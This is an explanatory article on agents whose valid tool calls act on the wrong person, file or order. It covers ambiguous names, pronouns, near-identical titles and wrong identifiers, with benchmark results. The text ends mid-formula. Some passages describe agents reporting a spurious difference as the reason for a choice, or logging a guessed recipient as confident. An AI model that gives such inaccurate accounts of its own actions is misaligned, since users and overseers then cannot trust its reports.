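# When an AI agent's valid tool call acts on the wrong file, record, person or account

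## How a valid tool call can point at the wrong thing

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can take actions as well as answer in text. It can search mailboxes, edit files, update customer records and issue refunds by calling tools, which are functions that a developer has written and made available to the model. An agent can choose the right tool and fill in its inputs validly, yet still email the wrong Alex or cancel the order next to the one the customer meant. A valid call to the right tool that acts on an entity the user did not mean is a wrong-referent error. An entity is any particular thing a tool can act on, such as a person, file, order or database, and the referent of a word or number is the entity it points to.

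### Tool calls, schemas and identifiers

The application, not the model, sends an AI agent's email. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes five steps. The application passes the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The application's code runs the function, the application sends the result back, and the model writes its answer to the user or makes another call. The model contributes only text, so for a message to reach a particular mailbox, that text must contain something the application can look up.

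Each tool comes with a schema, a declaration of its arguments, their types and their permitted values. The schema of an email tool might declare two required strings, `to` (in the format of an email address) and `body`, and forbid anything else. Suppose a user types "email Alex about the launch", the request with which Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, open their study of these errors. The model might produce this call:

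```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "alex.kumar@example.com",
    "body": "The launch has moved to Thursday."
  }
}
```

The string after `to` is an identifier, which a system uses to pick out one entity. Other tools take identifiers such as order numbers, file paths or ticket numbers. "Alex" doesn't work as an identifier in this company because two people share the name, Alex Chen on the launch team and Alex Kumar in customer success. The user meant Chen.

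### From the user's words to a mailbox

The request mentions "Alex" and "the launch" without saying which Alex or which launch. The user probably thinks both are obvious, and a colleague who sat in the same meeting would agree. But when the model writes the call, it can read only the text in its context: the conversation, earlier tool results and the developer's instructions. That text may not contain enough information for anyone to identify the target. The model can also misread the request, for instance by overlooking that "about the launch" is a clue to which Alex the user means.

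The agent next looks for entities that might fit. For "Alex", it could search the contact list, recent email threads, calendar attendees or a staff directory. The candidate set is the entities that still fit after the agent applies the available context. This set can contain too many entities, in this case both Alexes. It can also lack the right one, which is harder to notice. If the user means Alex Chen, who is a contractor, and the directory lists only employees, a search returns only Alex Kumar and the request looks unambiguous. Babu and Indukuri therefore want this search to keep every plausible candidate and leave the narrowing to a later step.

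The model then writes an identifier. With both addresses in its context, it can choose the wrong person. It can also choose the right person but write the wrong address, because it generates the address piece by piece.

Last, the application looks up the identifier and acts on whatever it finds, which may be the wrong target even if the model copied the identifier correctly. An old address may forward to a new member of staff. Order 1042 may exist in both the test database and the live one, and the application will change the order in whichever database it is connected to.

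In this example, the tool has an argument for "Alex" but none for "the launch". If the model takes "the launch" to mean some other project, the mistake ends up in the sentence about Thursday, which has no identifier to check. If the tool also took a thread and an attachment, the agent would have to turn "the launch" into a thread number and a document number, and it could get either one wrong.

The agent's reply may not show the user that it chose the wrong person. One sample result in OpenAI's guide includes the words "I've sent that email to Bob." A similar reply, "I've sent that email to Alex," would be true whichever Alex received the message.

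### The definition

Babu and Indukuri write an executed action as *a* = ⟨*t*, *B*, *x*⟩. Here *t* is the tool, *B* is the set of bindings that link the user's phrases to entities, and *x* is everything else. In the example *t* is `send_email`, *B* links "Alex" to Alex Kumar, and *x* is the text of the message. Write *t*\* for the correct tool, *e* for the entity the agent selected and *e*\* for the one the user intended. The error, which they name an entity binding failure, occurs when

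*t* = *t*\* and *e* ≠ *e*\*.

Both conditions have to hold. For the request to email Alex Chen, the four possible combinations look like this:

| Tool | Entity | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Successful action | An email goes to Alex Chen |
| Right | Wrong | Entity binding failure | An email goes to Alex Kumar |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong tool | Alex Chen gets a calendar invitation |
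| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong tool and wrong entity | Alex Kumar gets a calendar invitation |

An evaluation that scores only the choice of tool gives both emails full marks. In Babu and Indukuri's small test, the agents never chose a wrong tool, but those that had to proceed without asking acted on the wrong entity in about a quarter of runs.

When a request mentions several entities, binding any one of them wrongly counts as a failure. "Send Alex the latest launch document" refers to a person and a document, so sending the right document to the wrong Alex is a failure. Babu and Indukuri also weight each error by the tool involved, since opening the wrong document does less harm than deleting it.

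The definition assumes that there is an *e*\* to compare with. Sometimes two candidates fit equally well and nothing in the instruction or the system decides between them. Babu and Indukuri then treat any execution as unsafe, whatever the outcome, because the agent has guessed. A lucky guess reaches the entity the user meant, so it is not a wrong-referent error in the plain sense, but it still counts against the agent in their scoring. They concede that annotators may disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on, so readers of any error rate in this area need to know how its compilers decided that.

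### Why ordinary validation passes

An annotator writes *e*\* down before a test, but in live use only the user knows it, which is the underlying problem with validation.

*Gecko* (2026), which presents a simulated environment for refining tool calls, uses a typical set of rule-based checks. Its validator confirms that every required field is present and no undeclared field is included, then checks types, numeric bounds, permitted values, and the length and pattern of strings. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to making model output fit a schema, also lists predefined string formats, including email addresses and UUIDs (a standard form of long identifier).

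None of these checks would stop the email to Alex Kumar. The tool exists, and the call contains `to` and `body` and no other arguments. Both are strings, and `to` has the form of an email address. A range check doesn't apply because neither argument is a number, and if the tool took numeric contact IDs, the IDs of both Alexes would be in range. If the developer added a lookup to check that the recipient exists, it would succeed because Alex Kumar is a real employee. A permission check would also succeed because the user is allowed to write to him.

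Some providers prevent malformed calls. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that restricts the model, while it generates, to text that fits the schema, so a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers gets `2` and never "two". The guarantee covers only the name of the tool and the form of its inputs, so `2` would still satisfy it if the user had asked for three seats. OpenAI likewise warns that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes."

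A validator of this kind checks a call against the schema and perhaps a database of existing records. If an email meant for Chen is addressed to Kumar instead, it passes the same checks, because both addresses are well-formed and on file. A schema that rejected Kumar's address would catch this error, but it would also block every email the user does want to send him.

Iyer (2026) argues in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* that a checker that consults only the list of tools and their declared arguments accepts every well-formed call. If a model names one tool but supplies arguments meant for another, and they happen to fit, the checker cannot reject the call, because it differs from a correct one only in intent, which the list does not record. Iyer notes that these results follow from the definitions and are not deep theorems. The same reasoning applies to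 entities, if anything more easily, because one of the argument types in Iyer's scheme is an "opaque id", and the checker treats all identifiers of that type alike.

Listing the permitted recipients in the schema prevents the model from using an invented address, but the model can still choose the wrong Alex if both are on the list. When the application already knows the target, OpenAI recommends having the code supply it so the model doesn't have to choose. For example, if the application already has the order number from an earlier menu, the refund function should take no `order_id` argument. This doesn't work for "email Alex" because the application doesn't know which Alex the user means.

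Strict schemas can put some pressure on a model to guess. OpenAI's strict mode makes developers mark every field as required, so a model that is unsure of a value can't leave the field empty unless the field allows null. The model can still ask a question instead of making a call, unless the developer has turned on the setting that forces a call.

A check may also pass because it was not given the target. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, describes a GPT agent that had to submit a filtered bibliography, which the task identified as `cites_filtered_v3`. The agent queried whether the preconditions for submission held, received the answer "satisfied", and submitted `cset_filtered_61`. Its query had named the submission tool but no citation set, so the answer could not depend on which set the agent was about to submit. The study's evaluator blocked the call,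 but it could compare the argument with the value the task supplied. Checks in live use need a substitute for that value, such as the user's message or a record of where the argument came from.

### Errors that look similar

An agent that calls the wrong tool takes the wrong action, though the target may be correct. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to request $30. The agent instead proposes a transfer tool, which would send money out of the user's account. The paper separates this error from calls to the right tool with incorrect or ungrounded arguments. These argument errors include wrong-referent errors, but also others, such as transferring the wrong sum to the right person.

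An invented identifier that matches nothing is the easier case, because the existence check finds no record and the call fails. If the identifier happens to match a real record, the same mistake becomes a wrong-referent error. Whether a garbled order number causes one can therefore depend on which other orders the shop has taken.

Wrong values that do not identify an entity are also a separate problem. An agent may open the correct ticket and set the wrong status, or move the correct meeting to the wrong Thursday. In the notation above, *B* is right and *x* is wrong. Whether a wrong value is a reference error depends on the argument's role in the call, not its type. If a calendar tool cancels meetings by date, for example, a wrong date is a reference error because it selects a different meeting.

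Researchers do not always separate wrong-entity calls from other calls with wrong values. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents whose tools change over time, has a single category for calls with the correct tool and format but wrong values. The category includes swapped identities, wrong dates and made-up information, so readers can't tell from its total how many were wrong-entity calls.

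### The same slip in people

Psychologists call this kind of mistake a description error. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not intended. Description errors are one of his categories, and they happen when an intention is ambiguously or incompletely specified. For example, someone means to eat their own piece of bread but picks up another person's and bites into it, or puts the lid of the sugar bowl on the coffee cup. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), a book excerpt on interface design, summarizes the category as "The right action on the wrong object."

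The lid fits the wrong container because the two openings are the same size, much as a wrong value can pass a schema check because it has the right format. Norman also observed that people catch a slip only when something shows them that what they did isn't what they intended. The person who ate the wrong piece of bread noticed at once, but a person who had poured orange juice into the coffee cup noticed only on going to pour coffee. An agent that emails the wrong person gets no such signal when its tool reports a successful delivery. The comparison is limited because the person eating the bread knew which piece was whose, while a model may never have had the information needed to tell one Alex from the other.

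A valid call can reach the wrong target when a name, pronoun or description fits several entities. The model may also take a neighbouring identifier from a long context, or miscopy an identifier so that it matches another real record. Even a correct identifier can lead to the wrong target if the wrong account, branch, folder or database is active.

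## Names, pronouns and descriptions that fit more than one entity

In "email Alex about the launch", the name fits two people, and the topic may rule one of them out. Babu and Indukuri write the candidate set as *C*(*m*, *S*), where *m* is a mention (a word or phrase that refers to something) and *S* is the current state of the system, including its records. The mention is ambiguous when more than one entity is left in the set:

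|*C*(*m*, *S*)| > 1

"Alex" alone is ambiguous in this company, but in a request about the launch it identifies Chen, as long as the directory lists Chen on the launch team and the agent checks it. Ambiguity depends on the records as well as the words. If a second Alex joins the launch team on Monday, the same request that identified Chen on Friday fits two people, and the user may not know that anything has changed.

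The number of records a request could refer to can also depend on where the user types it. According to Lightfield's *Section 4C*, a help page for software that stores customer records, the product's agent searches all records from the global chat but stays within one record when the user asks from inside it. "Change the renewal date" therefore has perhaps hundreds of candidates in the global chat but only one inside a record.

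### From a list of matches to one target

Most agents get from a name to an identifier through a search. The messaging tools in *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents in a simulated set of applications, show the usual arrangement. The tool `fuzzy_search_uids_from_name` takes a name, which may be partial or misspelled, and returns possible user IDs. The tool `send_message` takes one user ID and the text. A request to message Alex then runs like this:

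1. The model picks out the mention, "Alex".
2. It passes the mention to the search tool.
3. The tool returns the matching IDs, ranked or in some other order.
4. The model copies one ID into `send_message`.

The agent picks one of the two Alexes between steps 3 and 4, and the quickest way is to take the first ID on the list. Suppose the search ranks people by how closely their names resemble "Alex". Both first names match perfectly, so the ranking can't separate them, and Kumar gets the message only because the database happened to return Kumar's record first.

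Babu and Indukuri define the choice as the candidate *e* with the highest score *s*(*m*, *e*, *S*), a number between 0 and 1 for how well the entity fits the mention. This rule always picks the top candidate, whether the two best scores are 0.95 and 0.30 or 0.71 and 0.70. Even if the scores are exactly equal, many programs return one of the candidates without an error (Python's `max` function returns the first). Babu and Indukuri therefore count a mention as resolved only if the best score passes a threshold and beats the runner-up by a set margin. They had no calibrated scores in their own experiment, so they approximated this test with prompts that made the model compare the candidates explicitly.

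However the agent chooses, its call contains one ID and the text of the message. The call leaves out the other Alex, his score and the reason for preferring Kumar, so a later check that reads only the call can't tell a close guess from a certainty. The *ComplexMCP* tools include `get_contact_info`, which fetches details about a contact and could help to separate two people with the same name. But `send_message` has no argument for those details, so a model that skips the lookup can write exactly the same call as one that made it.

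The vendor Lightfield warns that its agent "makes its best guess" when a question is ambiguous. Ambition, another vendor, advises users in its help page *How Do I Resolve an Incorrect Answer from the AI Agent?* to open a tab that shows the agent's sources, since the agent may have used the wrong user, group or time frame. Both pages deal with wrong answers, which the user can read and question. If an agent makes the same guess when sending a message, the user can object only after it is sent.

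### Shared names

Two people may both be called Alex, and a surname can match a whole family or, in a large firm, a dozen unrelated people. A customer database may hold a company, its subsidiary and a former account under nearly the same name.

Nicknames cause the opposite problem, since the right person may not match at all. *ComplexMCP* has a tool, `edit_remark`, that lets a user give a contact a private alias. If a user has saved Alex Chen as "Doc" and asks the agent to message Doc, a search of only official names will miss Chen, and a fuzzy match may return someone called Docherty instead.

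Context often shows which entity a shared name refers to. The topic of the message, the other people on the thread and the user's own team can each rule out candidates. But the agent has to fetch that context, because a search by name alone doesn't return it.

### Near-identical titles

Files, posts and meetings end up with similar names because people name them after their subject. A folder may contain "Launch plan", "Launch plan final" and "Launch plan final (2)", and a user who asks for "the launch plan" may mean any of them. A full title should match only one item, but agents sometimes open a different one even when the user types the full title.

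Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, studied agents that operate a phone by looking at screenshots and tapping. They filled ten apps with posts, songs, videos, chats and meetings to suit the interests of each of ten invented users, without changing the apps' layout. Each of six agents attempted 120 tasks per user, or 1,200 in all, such as opening a saved note or replying "Understood" in a particular chat. Most of the lists held 20 items.

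Half the tasks gave the target's visible label, such as the post "Looking for interesting flowers for a fashion project!" The other half described the same target, in this case as "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". Agents completed 59.3% of the tasks with labels and 40.7% of those with descriptions.

In two of the recorded failures, the user named the target and the agent chose a different item. On Reddit, one agent opened a post with a similar title when a little more scrolling would have shown the right one. On Bilibili, a video site, another agent tapped the wrong video in a list although the right one was visible on the screen. Neither request was ambiguous by the definition above. Both agents accepted something close to the title when an exact match was available.

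Park and colleagues present these as illustrations, not as a measure of how often each happens. Across all failed steps, agents picked a wrong item more often before the target appeared than after. They also did so more often when the target came from the user's own content than when it was an item planted identically for everyone. The step completion rate was, on average, 12.1 percentage points lower on screens filled with a user's content than on screens that look the same for all users. That gap includes every kind of failure, such as mistaken taps on buttons, so it is a rough upper limit on the harm done by similar items and gives little indication of their exact share.

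Similar titles are still a likely cause. The pipeline picked the content closest to each user's interests, so a gardener's feed would be full of gardening posts. Varying only how similar the items were would have tested this directly, but the study did not do that.

Part of the 18.6-point gap may come from target descriptions that fit more than one item. An automatic reviewer checked the wording, but Park and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee a single interpretation of every description, and they kept tasks with unresolved warnings in the test. If a feed contains two gardening posts that ask for flower ideas, an agent that opens the one the task didn't intend scores zero for a reasonable guess.

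These were also fairly small models, mostly with seven to nine billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), a size suited to phones. Park and colleagues improved one of them by training it in two stages. They first taught it from successful demonstrations, then let it attempt the same kind of task for pairs of users and rewarded the steps that went well in some attempts and badly in others. The second stage raised its task success from 55.1% to 64.5% on users it had not trained on. The researchers call this part exploratory because they chose the training tasks partly by looking at earlier results on the test users.

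### When the right match may still be out of sight

An agent that opens a near match before scrolling to the end may miss a better match further down. If the user's wording differs from the label in the system, waiting for an exact match won't work either, because there isn't one.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, tested how agents handle reworded instructions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent receives an instruction such as "put a book in sidetable" and discovers what is in the rooms, drawers and cabinets as it explores. The researchers reworded each of 226 instructions in 29 ways and changed nothing else. For example, the book became "a hardcover book" or "a novel", and the side table became "the end table". Each rewording was meant to pick out a single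 target.

Every model's success rate fell, by between 21% and 52% of its original value. Synonyms caused most of the decline, and longer descriptions that kept the original word had little effect. A seven-billion-parameter model trained in this environment with a method called GiGPO succeeded 89.2% of the time when the object kept its name and 12.1% when a synonym replaced it.

Limited vocabulary explains only part of the drop. When given the complete list of labels and asked which one "novel" referred to, the seven-billion-parameter models were right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for random choice. They did not have that list during the task. When the target was visible, the specially trained agents picked it up over 90% of the time under its original name, but only 20% to 56% of the time under a synonym. If an agent told to find a novel sees a book, it has to decide whether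 the book is the novel or whether an unopened drawer contains something labelled "novel".

Kim and colleagues also tested a "Greedy" method, which immediately replaced the user's word with the most similar label seen so far and passed the altered instruction to the agent. For the GiGPO model, this raised success on instructions with synonyms from 12.1% to 41.9%. On instructions that already used the right word, success fell from 89.2% to 62.5%, because the method had chosen a similar label before the exact match appeared. The model's overall success fell from 61.8% to 54.1%. Five general-purpose models with no training in the environment all did worse with Greedy, although two of the smallest trained models improved considerably.

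Their own method, BINDIntent, delays the choice while better candidates may remain unseen. At step *t*, let *p*ₜ be the estimated probability that one unseen object would fit the user's word less well than the best match so far, and let *k*ₜ be the number of places the agent has not yet opened. The probability that the best match will survive the rest of the search is then

*P*ₜ = *p*ₜ^*k*ₜ

With *p*ₜ at 0.9, the formula gives 0.59 when five drawers are unopened and 0.9 when one is. The method allows only exact matches at the start and accepts the near match more readily as *P*ₜ rises. The formula makes the crude assumption that each unopened place offers one candidate and that the candidates are independent, but the method worked better than either extreme. The GiGPO model reached 77.4% overall and kept 88.9% on unchanged names.

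An office agent faces a similar problem when a contact search returns results a page at a time. "Alexandra Chen" on the first page may be the person colleagues call Alex, or "Alex Chen" may be on the second page. The comparison shows that committing early hurts performance, but it can't tell us how often such an agent would choose the wrong recipient, because the models were small, the setting was a simulated house, and the scores record whether the agent finished the chore. In many of the failures, the agent left the right object where it was.

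### Pronouns

Suppose a user books a table for Friday and then a taxi to the restaurant, and the agent confirms both. The user then writes, "Actually, cancel it." "It" could mean the taxi, which was mentioned last. But cancelling dinner would make the taxi pointless, so the user may mean the table, or both. If one `cancel_booking` tool handles both bookings, a wrong guess is a wrong-referent error. If taxis and tables have separate tools, the same misunderstanding counts as a wrong-tool error, and a count of wrong-entity calls will miss it.

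In *HammerBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how models handle pronouns in requests to a phone assistant. They took fully specified requests and replaced one value in each, such as a person's name, a company, a product ID or a licence plate, with a pronoun that referred to information outside the request. This gave 1,175 single requests and 487 longer conversations. GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, scored 78.69% on fully specified single requests and 56.16% on those with pronouns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 79.86% to 55.83%.

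The 22.5-point drop for GPT-4o is in how often the model chose the right function and argument names, not in how often it acted on the right target. A call that cancels the wrong booking could pass, while one that leaves out the booking argument would fail. The fully specified requests also cover 1,063 tools and the pronoun requests only 463, so pronouns may not explain the whole drop. The multi-turn results allow a closer comparison, because Wang and colleagues used the same opening requests with and without pronouns in the user's later answers. They scored each model by the share of turns it completed before its first error. All ten models scored 4 to 14 points lower with pronouns, and GPT-4o fell from 74.36% to 66.34%.

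Pronouns are even harder to resolve when users change their minds. In another part of the benchmark, users revised a value they had already given. GPT-4o handled revisions made before the tool call, but its score dropped from 68.47% to 56.45% when they came afterwards. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model treats an executed call as finished and disregards what the user said before it. If a user moves a train booking from 1 June to 8 July and then writes "cancel it", "it" means the July train, but the June booking is still in the conversation.

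All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may well resolve more pronouns correctly. But in the table and taxi examples, the conversation supports both interpretations, so even a better model couldn't tell from it which one was meant.

### Descriptions that depend on the speaker or the moment

"The latest launch plan" sounds exact. Consider two files:

| File | Created | Last edited |
|---|---|---|
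| Launch plan v2 | 20 February | 9 March |
| Launch plan v3 | 2 March | 2 March |

Version 3 is the latest by number and creation date, but version 2 is the latest by edit date, perhaps because someone corrected a spelling mistake in the old copy. An agent that sorts files by "last modified" and takes the top result gets version 2. The model's choice of sort column determines which file it gets, and nothing in the result shows that a different sort order would have given version 3.

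Other descriptions depend on facts about the user. "My manager" refers to a different person for each employee. If an assistant types the request on behalf of an executive, "my" may refer to either of them, and a directory may list both a line manager and a project manager for the same person. Descriptions can also depend on the current date and a judgement about other people. In one task in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026), the agent must move "my first upcoming dinner with colleagues". To find it, the agent needs today's date and has to decide which guests are colleagues. If the guests at one dinner are two colleagues and a cousin, the calendar doesn't show whether the user would count it.

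Time seems to be a weak point for agents. In Babu and Indukuri's test, agents that had to act directly chose the wrong entity in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the method, when a calendar task involved working out which time the user meant. With shared names, they chose wrongly in a fifth of runs. A typical mistake was to reschedule an internal meeting about the launch when the user meant the launch event itself.

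### Plurals

When a request refers to more than one item, the ambiguity is about which set the user means. If the user asks the agent to delete all expired coupons, a search that returns forty results is expected, but they may not be the right forty. In "email the launch team", the team could mean the people listed under that heading in the directory, the members of a mailing list, or the people who attended last week's meeting.

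A request that refers to several people may not specify whether to act on them together or separately. "Tell the launch team about the delay" can mean one message to everyone or a separate message to each person. The difference may be trivial there, but it matters a great deal in "send Alex and Priya their contracts", because a single email with both contracts attached shows each of them the other's salary. The design of the tool can determine which the agent does before the model has considered the choice. An email tool with a list of recipients makes one joint message easy, while a tool like `send_message` in *ComplexMCP*, which accepts one ID at a time, steers the agent towards separate messages.

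Babu and Indukuri's definition doesn't catch the joint email because it checks each entity separately. Alex, Priya and both contracts are all correct, and the harm comes from how the contracts are paired with the people. To catch it, an evaluator has to record which contract was meant for which person.

A user's conditions can specify exactly which items to act on, but the agent may still have to look up more information to identify them. In another task from Allard and colleagues, the user wants to delete every event next month that has "Wine tasting" in its title and at least one attendee over 45. A title search finds the possible events but doesn't give anyone's age. In the recorded run, the agent looked up the attendees in the contact list, found a 70-year-old at one event, created the replacement the user had asked for and deleted the original by its ID. It then went through the later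 events in the same way. An agent that relied on the title search alone could have deleted a tasting with no attendees over 45.

### What the records can settle

The request about the wine events had a definite answer that the agent could look up, but other requests don't. One of Babu and Indukuri's tasks was to delete an old launch plan from a folder that held several. The models called the correct deletion tool and picked one of the plans.

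The examples so far divide like this:

| Request | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Email Alex about the launch | The directory, if it shows one Alex on the launch team |
| Email Alex, with no topic and two people of that name | The user, unless the conversation gives a clue |
| Open the latest launch plan | The file dates, once the meaning of "latest" is fixed |
| Cancel it, after a table and a taxi | The user, unless one booking is already cancelled |
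| Delete wine tastings with a guest over 45 | The calendar and the contact list |
| Delete the old launch plan, where there are three | The user |

To decide whether to search further, an agent can ask whether the available records would look different depending on what the user meant. If the user meant Alex Kumar, the email about the launch would probably concern a customer, and there might be a thread with Kumar about it, so the mailbox is worth searching. With the three old launch plans, the folder looks the same whichever one the user wants to get rid of, so searching further won't help.

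Searching too hard is also risky. Any two records differ somewhere, so an agent that keeps looking for a difference will always find one. One Alex may have a photo or a more recently updated contact card, or may come first in the alphabet. The agent may then report that difference as its reason for choosing that record.

### An agent's own rule for choosing a contact

In the study by Allard and colleagues, an agent wrote itself a rule for this situation. The agent attempted tasks in a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. After each task, it learned whether it had succeeded, reviewed what it had done and wrote a guideline for the future. Before a new task, another model selected up to 20 relevant guidelines and added them to the agent's instructions.

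The contact rule followed a failed task that included emailing the guests at a dinner. The agent had put the names "Sergei Kuznetsov" and "Viktor Kuznetsov" where the email tool required addresses, and the tool rejected them. In its review, the agent resolved to look up each name in the contacts first. If several contacts matched, it would "pick the best match deterministically" by exact name match, same city or most recent contact, and log the choice. If the match was ambiguous or no contact matched, it would ask the user. Finally, it would check that each address contained an @ sign and a domain.

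Much of this is sensible. If the user writes "Viktor Kuznetsov" and the search also returns Viktoria Kuznetsova, the exact match is very probably the person meant, because the user gave the full name to tell them apart. A fixed procedure can also be tested, since it behaves the same way each time, and a log lets someone check what happened when a message goes to the wrong person.

The other two criteria are weaker. Living in the same city is a reason to prefer one Alex for a lunch invitation, but not for a question about an invoice. The most recent contact is a fair guess if the user is continuing a conversation, but a poor one if the user wants to get back in touch with someone after a year. The rule applies both criteria whatever the request is about. It also sets no order of priority, so when one Alex lives nearby and the other wrote yesterday, the agent has to choose between the criteria.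 This makes the procedure less deterministic than its wording suggests.

If a user means Alex Chen nine times out of ten when she types "Alex", a rule that always selects Chen is right 90% of the time, but it sends Chen every "Alex" message she meant for her colleague Alex Kumar. A 10% error rate may look acceptable in a test, but this user can't write to Kumar through her agent unless she uses his surname.

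The instruction to ask if the match is ambiguous may not protect her, because the step before it has already narrowed the two people called Alex to the one who wrote most recently. An agent that follows the steps in order may seldom ask, unless it treats a choice by recency as still ambiguous, which the rule leaves to its judgement.

The lesson also came from a failure that could not teach the agent how to choose between people with the same name. The tool had rejected names used in place of addresses, and the agent fixed that problem correctly. But the failed run never showed it what happens when a message reaches the wrong Kuznetsov, and its check for an @ sign would accept either person's address.

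Allard and colleagues report that their full method raised success on held-out tasks from 48.3% to 56.1%. That figure is for all the selected guidelines together, and they give no separate result for the contact rule. When they withheld the outcome of each task, the agent judged correctly whether it had succeeded only 70% of the time. An agent that emails the wrong Alex in live use will probably also have to judge its own success, since the tool reports a delivery and the log shows a confident choice. A more useful log entry would also include the other Alex and the criterion used to choose between them.

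## Picking the wrong identifier out of a long context

Sometimes the user's meaning is clear and the right identifier is already in the context, but the model writes a different one into the call. Suppose a support worker uses one long session with an agent to deal with customers in turn. The agent has just checked the delivery of order 1017 for one customer. The next customer wants her money back for a kettle, and the agent looks up her orders:

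| Order | Item | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Desk lamp | 977 |
| 1042 | Kettle | 978 |
| 1043 | Toaster | 979 |

The refund tool takes one argument, `order_id`, and the right value is 1042. The schema would also accept these wrong values from the context:

- 1017, left over from the previous customer
- 1043, from the neighbouring row
- 978, from the right row but the wrong kind of number, since it identifies the invoice

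The call with 1017 refunds the previous customer, and the call with 1043 refunds the toaster. The call with 978 refunds a stranger if an order with that number exists, and fails otherwise. The model may still have identified the kettle correctly, and its reply would probably mention it. Out-of-date data can't explain any of these mistakes, because no record changes between the lookup and the refund. The model also hasn't miscopied a number, which is a separate fault.

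### The right museum and the wrong number

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From State to Action*, describe a wrong-kind error in detail. It comes from ToolDial, a collection of conversations in which an agent uses tools over several turns. A user asked about nearby attractions, and a search returned the Historical Museum and Central Park. The museum's row held three identifiers:

| Identifier | What it belongs to |
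|---|---|
| `osm_id_001` | OpenStreetMap, a public map |
| `museum_001` | The search service's own list of places |
| `Q123456` | Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things |

The user wrote, "I choose osm_id_001." The tool that fetches details, `Place_properties`, has an argument called `xid`, which takes the Wikidata identifier. The correct call was therefore:

```
Place_properties(lang="en", xid="Q123456")
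```

Guo and colleagues trained two models on such conversations, one to write the call directly and the other to write out its reasoning first. When tested, both chose the right museum and tool but put `museum_001` in `xid`, which wasn't the identifier the user had typed. Guo and colleagues attribute the error to a missing step between the user's choice and the call, in which the model would work out which of the row's identifiers the tool needs.

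This is a single conversation with a small model (1.7 billion parameters), so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is. A stricter schema could have caught this error because Wikidata identifiers of this kind begin with Q, but no such pattern distinguishes order numbers from invoice numbers in the shop's table.

### Splitting the call into four stages

Guo and colleagues' remedy, OODA-Tool, adds the missing step. It takes its name from "observe, orient, decide, act", a cycle that the military strategist John Boyd used to describe decisions in combat. The model goes through four stages for each turn:

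1. Observe records the user's goal, the entities involved, the current values and where each value came from. In the museum case, it matches `osm_id_001` to the museum's row and takes `Q123456` from that row.
2. Orient judges whether the agent has enough information to call a tool. If not, the agent may need to ask a question or recover from a failed call. It may also be able to answer directly or stop.
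3. Decide chooses the tools and their order but leaves the argument values blank.
4. Act fills in the values from the Observe record or from earlier tool results.

A controller program checks the output of each stage before the next one starts. If the Orient stage finds that information is missing, for example, the controller blocks the Decide stage from planning a call.

Guo and colleagues trained models of five sizes from the open Qwen3 family on ToolDial. They compared OODA-Tool with models trained to write the call in one pass, and with α-UMi, an earlier method that divides the work among a planner, a caller and a summarizer. A tool call counted as a success only if the tool and every argument matched the reference answer.

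| Parameters | Direct call | α-UMi | OODA-Tool | Gain over direct call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 78.2% | 82.9% | 85.1% | 6.9 points |
| 1.7 billion | 78.7% | 83.9% | 85.5% | 6.8 points |
| 4 billion | 80.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 7.0 points |
| 8 billion | 83.6% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 5.9 points |
| 14 billion | 90.4% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 4.5 points |

The gain is smaller in the two largest models, which suggests that bigger models already do some of this work without help. OODA-Tool leads α-UMi by only 1.0 to 2.2 points, so most of the improvement comes from dividing the task into stages, and less from which stages are used.

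Guo and colleagues also measured how often an agent writes the wrong action after identifying the right target. They included only turns in which every version of their system had recorded the right entity, values and sources, and had correctly judged whether to act. OODA-Tool's final action still contradicted its own record in 3.9% of these turns, compared with 10.7% when they merged Decide and Act into one stage. The contradictions include values copied from the wrong entity, row or field, but also superseded values and calls made when the agent should have asked a question. Guo and colleagues don't give separate figures for these.

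With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, OODA-Tool's four stages took 2.36 times as long as a direct call. They raised that model's success by 16.3 points on the hardest turns with long histories, but by only 3.2 points on the hardest turns that required several calls at once. If a customer returns both the lamp and the toaster, for example, the model has to match each number to the right refund, and errors of this kind were among the most common that remained.

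### How a model finds the item that goes with a name

Order numbers are arbitrary, so a model can't work out from the word "kettle" that the order number is 1042. It has to link the two as it reads the table and recover that link when it writes the call. Researchers call the link a binding and study it with made-up pairs. *Legible Failures* (2026), for example, pairs eight nouns with eight action words at random in every trial, so general knowledge can't help. It then adds 64 random tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, before the model has to identify the action paired with one of the nouns.

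In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied what happens inside models during such a task. They gave a model sentences like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by "What does Tim love?" They also gave it a second text, in which Joe loved ale, Ann loved pie, Pete loved jam and Tim loved tea, and asked what Ann loved. They then copied the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) from the end of the second text into the first to see how the answer changed.

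The copied activations could have carried several kinds of information, each leading to a different answer in the first text:

| Information carried over | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | Jam |
| The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

The models used all three. With 20 groups of items in the list, position alone determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others came from groups near the expected one, and the models chose groups less often the further away they were.

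Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized the process in a formula for the score of row *i*:

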